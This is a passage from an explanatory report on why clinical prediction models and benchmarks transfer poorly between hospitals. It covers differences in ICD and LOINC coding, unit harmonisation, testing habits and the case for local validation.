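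After the model goes live, the hospital needs to keep monitoring it. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose repeating the local test regularly and retraining the model when its performance drops, as software companies do with their models. Dutta and colleagues checked the AUROC every week and found no decline, but errors can grow without much change in the AUROC, as EuroSCORE's did over a decade.

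Even a good silent trial doesn't show that a model helps patients, because nobody acts on the model's predictions. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that Epic's sepsis model saves lives. That study reported 44% lower odds of in-hospital death from sepsis after alerts began, but it compared the periods before and after the alerts were introduced and identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff had started to recognise and code milder cases, the death rate would have fallen anyway.

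### Objections and replies

Small hospitals may have too few cases to test a model. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients with the outcome (or without it, if that group is smaller). The two small rural hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months. At that rate, each would need about a year to reach 100 and almost two years to reach 200, by which time patients and treatments may have changed. Checking results for separate ethnic groups would take far longer.

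One reply is that small hospitals can share the work with similar ones. Mass General Brigham trained a single model for its nine hospitals, and its AUROC was 0.89 both overall and in the two rural hospitals. Youssef and colleagues add that even a small amount of local data can help adjust a model. But adjusting a model takes less evidence than showing that it is safe, and an independent rural hospital has no large partner to do the analysis. Larger hospitals have less reason to skip testing, yet Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them first.

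Critics also object that results from separate local tests can't be compared. The Berlin results suggest that scores could differ by more than 0.1 for reasons unrelated to the model if each hospital chooses its own patients, definition and evaluation method. The four health systems in the 2026 study avoided this by running the same analysis on their own records and pooling the results without sharing patient data. Local testing therefore works better with the shared task definitions that supporters of OMOP and MEDS propose.

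A vendor with hundreds of customers can't run a study at each one, and if every customer retrains the model, the vendor has hundreds of versions to support. Epic built local training into its product, which moves much of the work to the hospitals. Futoma and colleagues warned that models that keep updating themselves would be very hard to regulate. Wu and colleagues explain that the US Food and Drug Administration now lets manufacturers plan changes in advance, but requires them to show that performance is reproducible.

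Some models do work well outside the health system where they were developed. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested a model from Duke University's health system in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community provider. It had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.96 at four sites. Futoma and colleagues accept that models for some medical images may work widely, and Nigam Shah of Stanford says the same of models that use only biology, in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022). Defenders of local testing can answer that Summa Health needed a local test to learn that the model worked there.

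A harder objection to local testing is that a model can pass for bad reasons. Futoma and colleagues describe a study in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because doctors treated them more intensively. A model trained on those records would rate asthma patients as low-risk and look accurate when tested in the same hospital. If staff then gave those patients less care, some could die. Futoma and colleagues want hospitals to ask both how often a model's predictions are right and why.

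Most advocates of local testing would keep shared benchmarks. Futoma and colleagues think the process of preparing data and training, testing and monitoring a model may carry over to other hospitals even when the model doesn't. Shah proposes that hospitals share recipes for building local models, which is close to what MEDS-DEV does. Wu and colleagues accept that a model needn't work everywhere, but argue that outsiders can't check claims about it without the code and data. Hospitals would then use shared benchmarks to help choose a method, and local tests to decide whether to use the resulting model.

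But the best method can change from one hospital to another. FoMoH showed this for calibration, and the Berlin study is another example. Its neural networks beat logistic regression under every evaluation method in Boston, but in Berlin logistic regression came close to them and sometimes did better. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, a 2026 study of intensive care, found that simple models trained on local data often outperformed complex ones trained elsewhere. A hospital testing a bought model would therefore do well to train a simple model on its own records and include it in the same silent trial.

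## Whether a diagnosis code means the same thing in two hospitals

Many of the benchmarks described above use diagnosis codes as the correct answers. The MIMIC-III benchmark uses billing codes to label which of 25 conditions a patient had, and a common data model such as OMOP lets researchers search for the same diagnosis at dozens of hospitals. Pooling the results makes sense only if those hospitals give the code to the same kinds of patients. If they don't, a model can score differently at two hospitals even though it works equally well at both. That would strengthen the case for testing on clinical notes or testing locally. Coding can differ because hospitals use different revisions of ICD, different national versions of the same revision, or the same version with different coding habits.

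### From a doctor's note to a code

A code usually starts as a phrase in a doctor's notes, such as "probable pneumonia". A coder, or in some countries the doctor, finds the matching entry in ICD and applies the national coding rules. *Coding rules for uncertain and "ruled out" diagnoses in ICD-10 and ICD-11* (Atolagbe, Romano and colleagues, 2024) compared these rules and found that they vary widely when the doctor wasn't sure.

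In American hospitals, coders record any inpatient diagnosis that is still "probable" or "suspected" at discharge as if it were confirmed. The rule ensures that a hospital gets paid for treating a likely illness even if the final test result isn't back. For outpatient visits, coders must record the symptoms instead. The same phrase can therefore produce a disease code for an inpatient and a symptom code for an outpatient, even within one hospital.

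Suppose a patient arrives with shortness of breath and wheezing and leaves with the note "?asthma ?bronchiectasis" (bronchiectasis is a lasting widening of the airways). The national rules would give these results:

| Country | What the coder records | Does the patient count as an asthma case? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, inpatient | Asthma and bronchiectasis | Yes |
| Canada | Asthma, with the prefix Q for "uncertain" | Only if researchers include codes with the prefix |
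| Australia | Shortness of breath and wheezing | No |
| South Africa | Shortness of breath and wheezing | No |

In Britain, the diagnosis code can depend on which word the doctor uses to express uncertainty. If the coder can't reach the doctor to ask, a "probable" heart attack is coded as a heart attack, but abdominal pain described as "likely" appendicitis is coded as abdominal pain.

### When a hospital changes to a new revision

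American hospitals switched from the ninth revision of ICD to the tenth in October 2015, and the number of diagnosis codes rose from about 14,000 to about 70,000. MIMIC-IV spans the switch, so it contains codes from both revisions. The US government published tables of equivalent codes, but in the 2009 edition more than 90% of the links from new codes to old ones were only approximate, according to *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes*.

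In *Are ICD codes reliable for observational studies?*, Nelson, Yin and colleagues (2024) examined how the switch affected coding in the US Veterans Affairs health system, which has more than a thousand sites. They used the government's tables to group old and new codes with the same meaning into clusters, and studied the 687 most heavily used clusters. For each cluster, they trained a model to forecast how often its codes would appear in the following week, based on earlier weeks, patient numbers, laboratory tests and prescriptions. If the old and new codes were equivalent and staff used them in the same way, the counts should have stayed close to the forecasts.

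In 323 clusters, the count in the first week after the switch was more than four standard deviations from the forecast. Confusion in the first few days can't explain all of this, because the median gap over the following year was still almost four standard deviations. The team reviewed a random sample of clusters by hand, judged that 66% showed problematic changes, and found no apparent explanation for 37%.

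Some change was to be expected because the new codes are more detailed, but the pattern varied widely from site to site. Nelson and colleagues compared each site with its own past, so regional differences in disease can't explain the variation. They conclude that ICD codes alone are not enough to define a reliable group of patients. In a benchmark whose records span 2015, a change in coding could look like a change in patients' health, even if all the data comes from one hospital.

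Countries are now switching from ICD-10, which WHO no longer maintains, to ICD-11, which took effect in January 2022. *ICD-11 and diabetes* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2024, 72 countries had begun to implement ICD-11 and another 50 were running or expanding pilots. Brazil plans to use it nationwide by 2027, and South Korea and Australia are aiming for 2031. *A case for the introduction of the ICD-11 in Germany* (Stausberg, Bartkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Malaysia finished its switch in 2025 and that Germany has not set a date. Because countries are switching at different times, researchers will have to combine ICD-10 and ICD-11 data for years.

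Converting ICD-10 codes to ICD-11 will be harder for some countries than others. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which software matched 84% of Canada's ICD-10 codes to ICD-11 but only 56% of American ones. ICD-11 also lets coders join several codes, for example to record a diabetic eye disease, its severity and which eye it affects. This captures more detail but gives coders more ways to differ. In a Korean trial with 172 cases, agreement on the ICD-11 codes was 34.2%, and 22.9% when a diagnosis needed joined codes. Agreement will probably improve with practice, but data from the first few years of ICD-11 may be especially unreliable.

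### An American model in Germany

More than twenty countries have made their own versions of ICD-10. The United States uses ICD-10-CM, Canada ICD-10-CA and Germany ICD-10-GM, which is designed for billing. Australia's ICD-10-AM is also used in New Zealand, Ireland and Saudi Arabia. The versions share much of their structure but differ in the detailed codes, which is a problem for a model that takes those codes as inputs.

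An American team trained a model to spot likely ATTRwt-CM patients from the diagnosis codes in insurance claims. ATTRwt-CM is a treatable disease in which a misfolded protein builds up in the heart muscle, but doctors often mistake it for ordinary heart failure. Muratovic-Colic, Hübner and colleagues (2026) tested the model at Charité in Berlin in *Transferability of a US claims-based machine learning model for ATTRwt-CM identification*.

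The German patients had 946 different codes, which the Berlin team converted in three steps:

1. They found 721 codes that were identical in the German and American versions.
2. They matched another 119 by their first three characters.
3. They looked up the other 106 by hand.

Some German codes lost detail when converted to American ones. For example, the code for a *Pseudomonas* infection that resists several antibiotics became a general code for a bacterial infection.

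The larger loss was in the model's inputs. The German records could supply only 640 of the 1,872 inputs the model uses. Six of the ten most important, mostly detailed types of heart failure, have no German equivalent. The model treats a missing input as a condition the patient doesn't have, so it misses these conditions in German patients who have them.

The American version of ICD-10 has a specific code for wild-type transthyretin amyloidosis (ATTRwt), but the German version doesn't, and German doctors use either E85.4 or E85.8. Researchers tested a model on 120 patients from Charité's amyloidosis centre, trying both codes as the correct answer. The AUROC was 0.68 with E85.4, 0.57 with E85.8 and 0.71 when either code counted. The same model had scored 0.80 at an American hospital with E85.4. In a second test, which added heart failure patients from another study and could use only 54 inputs,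 the AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.51, no better than guessing.

These scores partly reflect faulty labels. The team drew all 120 patients from a list of people with the disease, but when E85.4 was the correct answer, 44 of them counted as not having it. The published counts imply that 20 of those 44 had the other code, E85.8. The model lost points for flagging these patients, although they were ill. The study is too small to show how much of the drop comes from missing inputs and how much from labels, but both problems arise from the coding system, and a hospital that bought the model would face them too.

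### The same illness in Toronto and Stanford

Differences remain even when researchers look for the same illness in similar patients over the same period. In *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, Guo et al. (2024) compared 59,298 children's admissions at SickKids in Toronto with 24,639 at Stanford, all from June 2018 to August 2022. The two groups were similar in age and length of stay.

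The team chose seven conditions that a blood test can reveal, such as acute kidney injury and high potassium. This gave them a check on the codes that didn't depend on the codes themselves. They labelled each admission once by whether it had a relevant diagnosis code, and again by whether a test result crossed a set threshold. Five of the conditions show the pattern:

| Condition | Coded, Toronto | Coded, Stanford | Severe test result, Toronto | Severe test result, Stanford |
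|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 0.3% | 4.6% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| High potassium | 0.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Anaemia | 1.6% | 17.2% | 4.5% | 7.8% |
| Low platelets (clotting cells) | 0.3% | 8.7% | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| Low neutrophils (a white blood cell) | 1.3% | 3.2% | 3.9% | 2.6% |

Stanford used codes more often than Toronto for all seven conditions. After adjustment for age, the odds that a Stanford admission had the code were 2.2 (low neutrophils) to 18.4 (high potassium) times those in Toronto. The test results were much closer, with odds ratios between 0.7 and 2.9, and the remaining differences were partly because Stanford ordered more tests. The difference in coding is clearest in the last row, where severe results were more common in Toronto but codes were more common at Stanford.

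Across both hospitals and a group of Stanford adults, diagnosis codes were rarely wrong but often missing. On average, only 20% of patients with the abnormal result had the code, while 98% of those without the result had no code. Guo et al. couldn't establish why Toronto coded less, but they mention two possible reasons: differences between Canadian and American practice, and differences in how each hospital processes its data. American hospitals also have a financial reason to code thoroughly, because their payments depend on codes.

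This difference in coding could make a perfect model look much less precise in Toronto than at Stanford. A model that flagged exactly the admissions with severely high potassium would flag 810 in Toronto and 588 at Stanford, but only 38 admissions in Toronto and 353 at Stanford have the diagnosis code. If researchers scored the model against the codes, only 5% of its alarms would count as correct in Toronto, compared with 60% at Stanford, even if every coded child were among those flagged. The AUROC would still be above 0.99 at both hospitals, because the flagged admissions without a code are a tiny share of all admissions without one, so a benchmark that reported only the AUROC would miss the problem.

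The AUROC is reliable only if the missing codes are spread fairly evenly, and in Toronto they may not be. At Stanford, wards with more abnormal results also had more codes, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.87 depending on the condition. In Toronto, the correlations were 0.01 to 0.36. A model trained on Toronto's codes could learn which wards record codes diligently instead of which children are ill.

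The study covers only seven conditions, all defined by a blood test. Doctors may see little need to code a high potassium result that is already in the record, and may code a cancer or a stroke more reliably.

### How grouping changes who counts as a case

Researchers usually merge ICD codes into groups before using them as labels, as the MIMIC-III benchmark did. One common scheme is phecodes, developed for genetic studies. The latest version described in *Evaluating phecodes, clinical classification software, and ICD-9-CM codes for phenome-wide association studies* sorts 15,558 ICD-9-CM codes into 1,866 groups. *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes* could link only 84% of the groups to a code in WHO's ICD-10, so the other 16% would be empty in a country that uses it, even if patients there have those conditions.

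Grouping can also blur medical distinctions. Nestor, Krishna Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in transformation*, studied 585 kidney-related ICD codes from Columbia's hospital system. Phecodes covered 95% of them, and a single phecode combined 51. Three kidney specialists rated how well each group preserved the meaning of the original code. They rated 39% of the phecode matches poor and 22% good. For SNOMED CT, 99% of the matches were good, but the translation tables covered only 35% of the codes. The specialists saw only the names of the codes and groups. A broad group may still suit a genetic study that needs many cases, but it is a poor label for a model meant to help choose a treatment.

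Rheumatoid arthritis shows how much the choice can matter. Hripcsak, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of vocabulary mapping for conditions on phenotype cohorts*, started from a published definition made of four ICD-9 codes. They translated it into SNOMED CT, which arranges diseases in a hierarchy from general to specific, and counted the patients it found in a large New York hospital database:

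| Definition of rheumatoid arthritis | Patients |
|---|---|
| The four original ICD-9 codes | 9,655 |
| The SNOMED CT concepts that those codes translate to | 9,655 |
| The same concepts and everything below them in the hierarchy | 34,758 |

The broadest version added 25,103 patients outside the original definition. One of the four codes covers "rheumatoid arthritis and other inflammatory polyarthropathies", and its SNOMED CT counterpart probably has many other joint diseases below it in the hierarchy. A paper could describe all three versions as "rheumatoid arthritis", but nearly three in four patients in the broadest one would not meet the original definition.

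### Why accurate translation doesn't settle the matter

Hripcsak and colleagues, several of whom belong to OHDSI, the community that maintains OMOP, tested nine disease definitions on a database of more than five million patients, with mostly reassuring results. When they wrote the SNOMED CT version of each definition by hand, four of the nine selected exactly the same patients as the original codes, and the largest error was 0.26% of cases. Simple automatic translation was less accurate, with the largest error for rheumatoid arthritis and errors of up to 10% for the other definitions.

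Most of the errors arose when two ICD codes were translated into one SNOMED CT concept. For example, ICD-9 has separate codes for diabetic coma in type 1 and type 2 diabetes, but both translate to "coma associated with diabetes mellitus", so the type is lost. The team compared its 0.26% error rate with an earlier estimate that 14% of diagnosis codes in patient records are wrong. This suggests that translation is a minor source of error and that researchers can reasonably write one definition for many hospitals.

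This is consistent with the findings from Toronto and Stanford, because the two studies measured different steps. Hripcsak and colleagues asked whether a translated definition finds the same patients as the original billing codes at a single hospital system. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether those patients had the disease. Guo et al. asked whether patients with the condition got a code at all. Even a perfect translation of Toronto's 38 high-potassium codes would find only those 38 admissions and miss at least 772 others with severe results.

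*Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* reported weaker results for 276 disease definitions written in older British codes. A single SNOMED CT concept, with everything below it, could represent 257 of them. It selected exactly the same patients as the original definition for only 29, though about half had an F1 score above 0.9. This test was harder because each disease had to fit under one concept, whereas the New York team could combine as many as it needed.

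Translations between codes also need upkeep. Dymshyts (2024) checked OHDSI's library of shared disease definitions against later versions of its vocabularies and found that changes affected 343 of the 599 definitions. However, Hardin (2025) found that patient groups mostly stayed stable after updates, with a few large exceptions, notably for menstrual bleeding, where SNOMED CT had rearranged its hierarchy. A benchmark should still state which vocabulary version it uses, because otherwise the same program could select different patients after an update.

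### Whether AI can do the translating

Clinicians and coding experts took three years to build the American tables that link ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes, so automating this work is attractive. In *On embedding-based automatic mapping of clinical classification system*, Purja Pun, Obst and colleagues (2026) matched codes automatically using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The basic method creates an embedding of each code's description and pairs each old code with the new code whose embedding is closest. It fails when the two systems name the same illness differently, or when one is more detailed than the other.

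To improve the basic method, the team added each code's parent categories and a short description written by an LLM. When the closest match was a broad heading, an LLM chose one of the specific codes below it or rejected them all. The team tested the improved method on codes for infections, lung diseases and digestive diseases, translating between the American versions of ICD-9 and ICD-10 and between Australia's ICD-10 and ICD-11. Its first choice agreed with the existing translation tables 77.6% of the time, compared with 71.0% for the basic method.

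The LLM descriptions helped the method match "ornithosis with pneumonia" with "*Chlamydia psittaci* infection", two names for an illness people catch from birds. But the method also wrongly matched a pouch in the wall of the appendix with pouches in the colon. Its true accuracy is uncertain because the existing tables are inconsistent. The test also counted any partial match as correct when one old code corresponded to several new ones. The LLMs were small open models, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better. Purja Pun and colleagues recommend that the software offer experts a ranked list of candidates, which is sensible because about one in five of the method's first choices differs from the tables.

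Better translation software would make it easier to convert records, but it can't supply a diagnosis that nobody coded. A more promising use of LLMs is to assign new codes from the doctor's own words instead of converting the old ones. Stausberg and colleagues propose this for Germany, where software would turn one written diagnosis into ICD-10, ICD-11 and SNOMED CT codes together. If hospitals ran the same software under the same rules, differences between their coders would matter less. The notes would still have to contain the diagnosis, and Zhou and colleagues describe a pilot in West China in which medical records often lacked the detail that ICD-11 requires. Researchers could test the idea by having one model code the notes from Toronto and Stanford, then comparing its codes with the children's blood results.

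## Whether laboratory results can be compared across hospitals

Blood results like those from Toronto and Stanford seem the most promising data for a benchmark that pools many hospitals, because they come from a machine rather than a coder. A result of 5.5 means the same thing in two hospitals only if their laboratories measured the same substance, gave it the same code, used the same unit and had equipment that produces the same result from the same blood. Doctors also decide who gets tested, and their habits can differ even where the laboratories' results are comparable.

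### One name, two measurements

Even within one country, laboratories may report vitamin D as "Calcidiol", "Calciol", "25-OH-Vitamin D" or several other names, as Bietenbeck and Streichert (2021) describe in *Preparing Laboratories for Interconnected Health Care*. Software needs a list of synonyms to recognise that these results are related, but the list can wrongly treat different substances as the same. Calciol is the vitamin itself, while calcidiol is the form the liver turns it into and the one doctors usually measure.

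A benchmark can also mistakenly use one name for two measurements. In *One Loss to Rule Them All*, Jing, Jeanselme and colleagues (2026) trained foundation models on MIMIC-IV and on Columbia's records. Among other tasks, the models had to predict four laboratory results, including "Oxygen", four hours ahead in patients with sepsis. In the MIMIC-IV data, "Oxygen" is the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood (PaO2), while in the Columbia data it is oxygen saturation (SpO2), the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen.

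In a healthy person, oxygen pressure in millimetres of mercury and oxygen saturation in percent are both usually in the 90s, so it is easy to miss a mix-up. In a patient on a ventilator, the pressure can rise to several hundred, but saturation can't exceed 100%. The team defines both measurements in an appendix and reports the two databases separately, so it didn't mix the values. But the two "Oxygen" scores come from different tasks. On MIMIC-IV, the foundation models' typical error was 55 to 59 millimetres of mercury, which would be implausibly large for saturation.

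### What a LOINC code contains

LOINC, the code system for laboratory tests, exists to remove this kind of ambiguity. Each code stands for a fixed combination of six parts. Three glucose codes show how they work:

| Part | What it specifies | 2339-0 | 15074-8 | 2350-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | The substance | Glucose | Glucose | Glucose |
| Property | The kind of quantity | Mass per volume | Moles per volume | Mass per volume |
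| Time | One moment or a period, such as 24 hours | One moment | One moment | One moment |
| System | The sample | Blood | Blood | Urine |
| Scale | A number, a category or text | Number | Number | Number |
| Method | How the laboratory measures it | Blank | Blank | Blank |

Because the property is part of the code, a laboratory that reports glucose by weight needs a different code from one that reports it by number of molecules. The creatinine result of 1.4 milligrams per decilitre in the earlier example has the code 2160-0, but the same concentration reported as 124 micromoles per litre has another code. A researcher who searches many hospitals for only one of the two codes will miss the results stored under the other. Northern European countries mostly use a different system, called NPU, which has three parts instead of six.

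LOINC's detail makes it hard to choose the right code. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps and Similarities in Research Use LOINC Codes*, examined 162 common tests at seven Korean university hospitals and found that 51 of them needed more than one code. For example, LOINC has separate codes for glucose measured an hour after a meal and an hour after a 75-gram sugar drink. The type of sample is also easy to confuse. Jing and colleagues match MIMIC's ordinary glucose test to Columbia's code for glucose in whole blood, while a mapping table in *lab*, a paper on software for laboratory records, gives it the code for serum or plasma, the liquid part of blood. Glucose readings are roughly a tenth lower in whole blood than in plasma.

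### How often the code is wrong

Many results have no LOINC code. In *LOINC Implementation Approaches in Academic Medical Research Centers*, a survey of American institutions, 15 sites estimated what share of their tests they had coded. The estimates ranged from 8% to 97% and averaged 74%.

Estimates of the error rate among coded tests vary just as widely. *Encoding laboratory testing data* (Cholan, Pappas and colleagues, 2022) compared the codes used at five American medical centres with those the equipment manufacturers recommend for the same tests. The codes differed for 136 of 331 tests, or 41%. The team chose the centres, which included Johns Hopkins and Yale, partly for their strong information technology.

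The 41% mismatch rate overstates the error rate. The *LIDR White Paper* points out that the team didn't assess which code was correct. Some hospitals had used a code that leaves the method blank, which is less specific but still valid. Others had coded urea by weight where the manufacturer recommended moles, which may have been right for how they reported it. One centre accounted for 108 of the 136 mismatches and hadn't recorded the exact model of its instruments. The other four centres together had a mismatch rate of 21% (28 of 132).

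Park and colleagues had specialists review 962 codes. The specialists accepted 82.3%, though only 66% were the best choice. The most common fault was a code for the wrong substance, such as vitamin D3 for a test of total 25-hydroxyvitamin D. Only two of the seven hospitals had a written procedure for choosing codes.

McDonald, Baik and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-mappings between a producer’s quantitative test codes and LOINC codes*, found a much lower error rate by counting results instead of tests. They used software and manual review to check 179 million coded results from two data collections in PCORnet, an American research network, and 4.6% had the wrong code. Common tests carry more weight in this count, and hospitals tend to code them well. The error rate was 0.4% in blood chemistry, which includes glucose and creatinine, and 7.5% in haematology, which covers blood cells.

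An average error rate of 4.6% can hide serious problems at one hospital. If a laboratory links a local test to the wrong code, every result of that test is miscoded, so the errors don't average out. But they are fairly easy to detect. About half were in the property part of the code, where a result's unit reveals the mistake. For example, a result in milligrams can't belong to a code for moles. An automatic check for such contradictions reduced the error rate to 0.1%.

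### Why 5.5 can look like a medical emergency

Most American laboratories report glucose in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), while British ones use millimoles per litre (mmol/L). A millimole of glucose weighs about 180 milligrams, so 5.5 mmol/L is about 990 milligrams per litre, or 99 mg/dL, which is a normal result. If a model trained on American records treats the 5.5 as mg/dL, the result appears to be a life-threatening low. In the reverse case, a normal American result of 99 treated as mmol/L is equivalent to almost 1,800 mg/dL, an extreme high. A benchmark would count both unit errors as failures of the model.

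During the pandemic, the National COVID Cohort Collaborative began collecting records from American health systems in the OMOP format. In *Harmonizing units and values of quantitative data elements*, Bradwell, Wooldridge and colleagues (2022) describe repairing units in its table of more than 3.1 billion laboratory measurements from 55 data partners. They chose 52 variables relevant to COVID-19 and picked one standard unit for each. After clinicians reviewed every conversion formula, the team converted the values and removed any outside an accepted range.

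A conversion formula works only if the unit is known, and 41% of the contributors' records had no unit. The team inferred units from the distribution of the values. Unlabelled glucose results that cluster around 5.5 are almost certainly in mmol/L, and those that cluster around 100 in mg/dL. When a contributor had left out the unit for all its results on a test, the team compared those results with the pooled values of all contributors, using a statistical test of whether the two sets had the same distribution. This supplied units for 78.2% of the records without them. The method needs pooled data, so it is harder to apply when records stay in each hospital, as they do in the MEDS project's benchmark.

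In Germany, many of the unit differences were trivial. Rosenau, Behrend and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Harmonization Potential in Health Care Data Through Iterative Refinement*, compared samples of laboratory records at 20 university hospitals with the units that a national research portal expects. For 368 LOINC codes, at least one hospital's records didn't match. In 59 cases the difference was a capital or small "l" for litre, and in 177 the units differed only by a power of ten. Some laboratories, mostly in eastern Germany, still use "Gpt/L" (billions of particles per litre), which isn't in the standard list of computer-readable units. The team estimates that simple rules would resolve 298 of the 368 cases, or 81%.

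A German project called POLAR_MI had to deal with these differences while doing research. Kesselmeier, Thalheim and colleagues (2026), in *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records*, describe how it studied medication risks in adult inpatients without giving its analysts access to patient records. The process had four steps:

1. The analysts wrote programs and sent them to the hospitals.
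2. Each hospital took a single copy of its relevant records in the FHIR format and ran the programs on it.
3. Each hospital checked the resulting summary statistics for privacy problems and uploaded them.
4. The analysts pooled the statistics with a method that allows for differences between hospitals.

Ten hospitals contributed 788,127 stays by 501,613 patients. The hospitals had chosen different LOINC codes for the same substance, so the analysts had to check in advance which codes each hospital used. If they left out a code, the results of the hospital that used it counted as missing. The same unit appeared as "mg/dL", "mg / dL" and "mg dL^−1". Sometimes the number didn't fit its unit, and the analysts often discovered this only during the analysis.

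### How well automatic correction works

*Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* (Naliyatthaliyazchayil, 2026) reports the highest success rate. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues work for ConcertAI and corrected the company's own database of about 10 million American cancer patients. Their software first checks whether the unit fits the code. If a record has the code for glucose by weight but the unit mmol/L, the software switches to the code for glucose in moles. It then converts the result to a preferred unit, or fills in the unit if there is none. It makes a change only if the new value is plausible, which for glucose means between 40 and 400 mg/dL.

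Sometimes two corrections are possible. A result marked "g/dL" may really be in grams, so the software should multiply it by 1,000 to convert it to mg/dL, or it may already be in mg/dL and someone left out the "m". The software picks the correction that gives a plausible value. If both do, it picks the one closer to the test's usual median.

Across 6.34 billion results, the share with the correct unit rose from 73.1% to 99.7%. A unit counted as correct only if it matched the company's table, so a valid result in another unit counted as incorrect before the conversion. The accuracy check compared the distribution of corrected values with that of values known to be right, which can't catch every individual mistake. One of the article's tables lists glucose under the code for a platelet count.

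Plausibility ranges can cause errors because some real patients have results outside them. In a diabetic emergency, glucose can reach 40 mmol/L, or about 720 mg/dL. If that result arrives as "40" with no unit, under the code for glucose by weight, the software could label it 40 mg/dL, making a dangerously high result look dangerously low. Bradwell and colleagues avoid this by judging all of a laboratory's results together, but they discard converted values outside the accepted range, which could remove some of the most relevant patients from a benchmark for emergencies.

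These weaknesses affect a small share of results. Units are still the easiest of these problems to fix, because converting them is simple arithmetic once the unit is known, and hospitals that label their results properly from the start don't have to guess the unit.

### Different machines, different numbers

Two laboratories can use the same name, code and unit for a test and still get different numbers from the same blood. Bietenbeck and Streichert explain that glucose measurements are well standardised, but many tumour markers, substances that doctors use to follow a cancer, have no agreed reference standard, and their results differ substantially between manufacturers. They recommend putting the manufacturer in the name of the test, as in "CA 19-9 (manufacturer X)", and recording an identifier for the device. LOINC has no part for the manufacturer.

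For some other tests, LOINC has separate codes for different methods. Laboratories measure lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged cells, by running a chemical reaction in one of two directions, and each direction has its own code. But hospitals often leave out the method or choose the wrong one. Method errors made up 29% of the distinct wrong codes that Park and colleagues found.

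Comparing each result with the laboratory's own reference range, the interval it treats as normal, is one possible remedy, but laboratories set their ranges in different ways. Bietenbeck and Streichert report that a few run their own studies, some estimate the range from routine results, and most copy it from the manufacturer or the scientific literature. If two laboratories use the same machine but one sets its upper limit at 40 and the other at 50, the first would record a result of 60 as 1.5 times the limit and the second as 1.2 times.

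Ranking each result among the laboratory's own results avoids the reference range, but the rank then depends on which patients the laboratory tests. The same moderately raised creatinine would rank high in a general practice and low in a kidney clinic, even when the two patients' kidneys work equally well.

Kesselmeier and colleagues cite an international COVID-19 study that used only five laboratory values and still found large differences within hospitals, between hospitals and between countries. Laboratory and clinical routines may explain part of this. Better reference materials would make future results easier to compare, but manufacturers and laboratories would have to adopt them. Researchers can't correct results already in databases if nobody recorded which machine produced them.

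### Tests that nobody ordered

A clinician's worry about a patient can affect when a test is done and whether it is ordered at all. A missing result therefore also carries information, and a model can learn from it without any test values.

Two hospitals with identical patients could differ in when they measure lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Hospital A might measure it only in patients who look very ill, while hospital B measures it in everyone.

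| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with a lactate test | 100 | 1,000 |
| Deaths among tested patients | 30 | 39 |
| Deaths among untested patients | 9 | No untested patients |
| AUROC of a model that knows only whether the test took place | 0.85 | 0.50 |

At hospital A, 30% of tested patients die, compared with 1% of the others, so whether a patient was tested is a good predictor of death. At hospital B, every patient is tested, so it predicts nothing. A model trained at hospital A only on whether patients were tested would give all 1,000 patients at hospital B a 30% risk and expect 300 deaths instead of 39. Real models also use the test results, so they would lose less accuracy. Correcting the codes and units wouldn't help, because hospital B's results are already accurate.

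It isn't clear how large this effect is in practice. The Toronto and Stanford study found that Stanford ordered more tests, but the large studies of codes and units used existing results and didn't measure whom doctors chose to test. Kesselmeier and colleagues warn that some measurements depend on how ill the patient is, the medical specialty and whether a doctor suspects a particular disease. They add that keeping only patients with comprehensive records can bias a study towards sicker people.

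A result can also be missing because a ward's computer system isn't connected to the server that supplies the data, as was the case for some wards in the German project. For example, the share of stays with any medication data ranged from 10% to 100% across the hospitals. FHIR has a field for the reason a value is absent, but hospitals rarely filled it in. A model therefore can't distinguish a patient who didn't need a test from one whose results never reached the server.

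Researchers can try to hide missing test results by filling them in with normal values, but a model may learn to identify the filled-in values because they are exactly the same for many patients. Removing all information about which tests clinicians ordered would also discard a signal that is useful within one hospital.

A model trained on one hospital's records can learn that hospital's testing habits, which may later change. If hospital A made lactate part of its routine admission tests, its model would start to overestimate risk, much as it would at hospital B. Hospitals choose which patients to test on medical and financial grounds, and are unlikely to change that for a benchmark. But a benchmark can include the share of patients at each hospital who had each test, so that readers can see when a drop in a model's score coincides with a difference in testing.

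## How much the definition of the task decides the result

Two research groups can get results that are impossible to compare even when they use the same records from the same hospital, which removes differences in codes, units and testing habits. This is because each group decides which patients to include, when the model makes its prediction and what counts as the outcome. MIMIC is a good dataset for measuring the effect of these decisions because many groups have used it for what they all call mortality prediction.

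### Rebuilding 28 mortality studies

Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, tried to rebuild the patient groups of 28 published studies that used MIMIC data to predict deaths. The studies contained 38 experiments, which differed in the outcome, the patients or the hours of data used. For each experiment, they selected patients according to the paper's description and trained two standard models, logistic regression and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. They gave both models a short list of inputs, such as the first, last, highest and lowest heart rate, and didn't tune either model.

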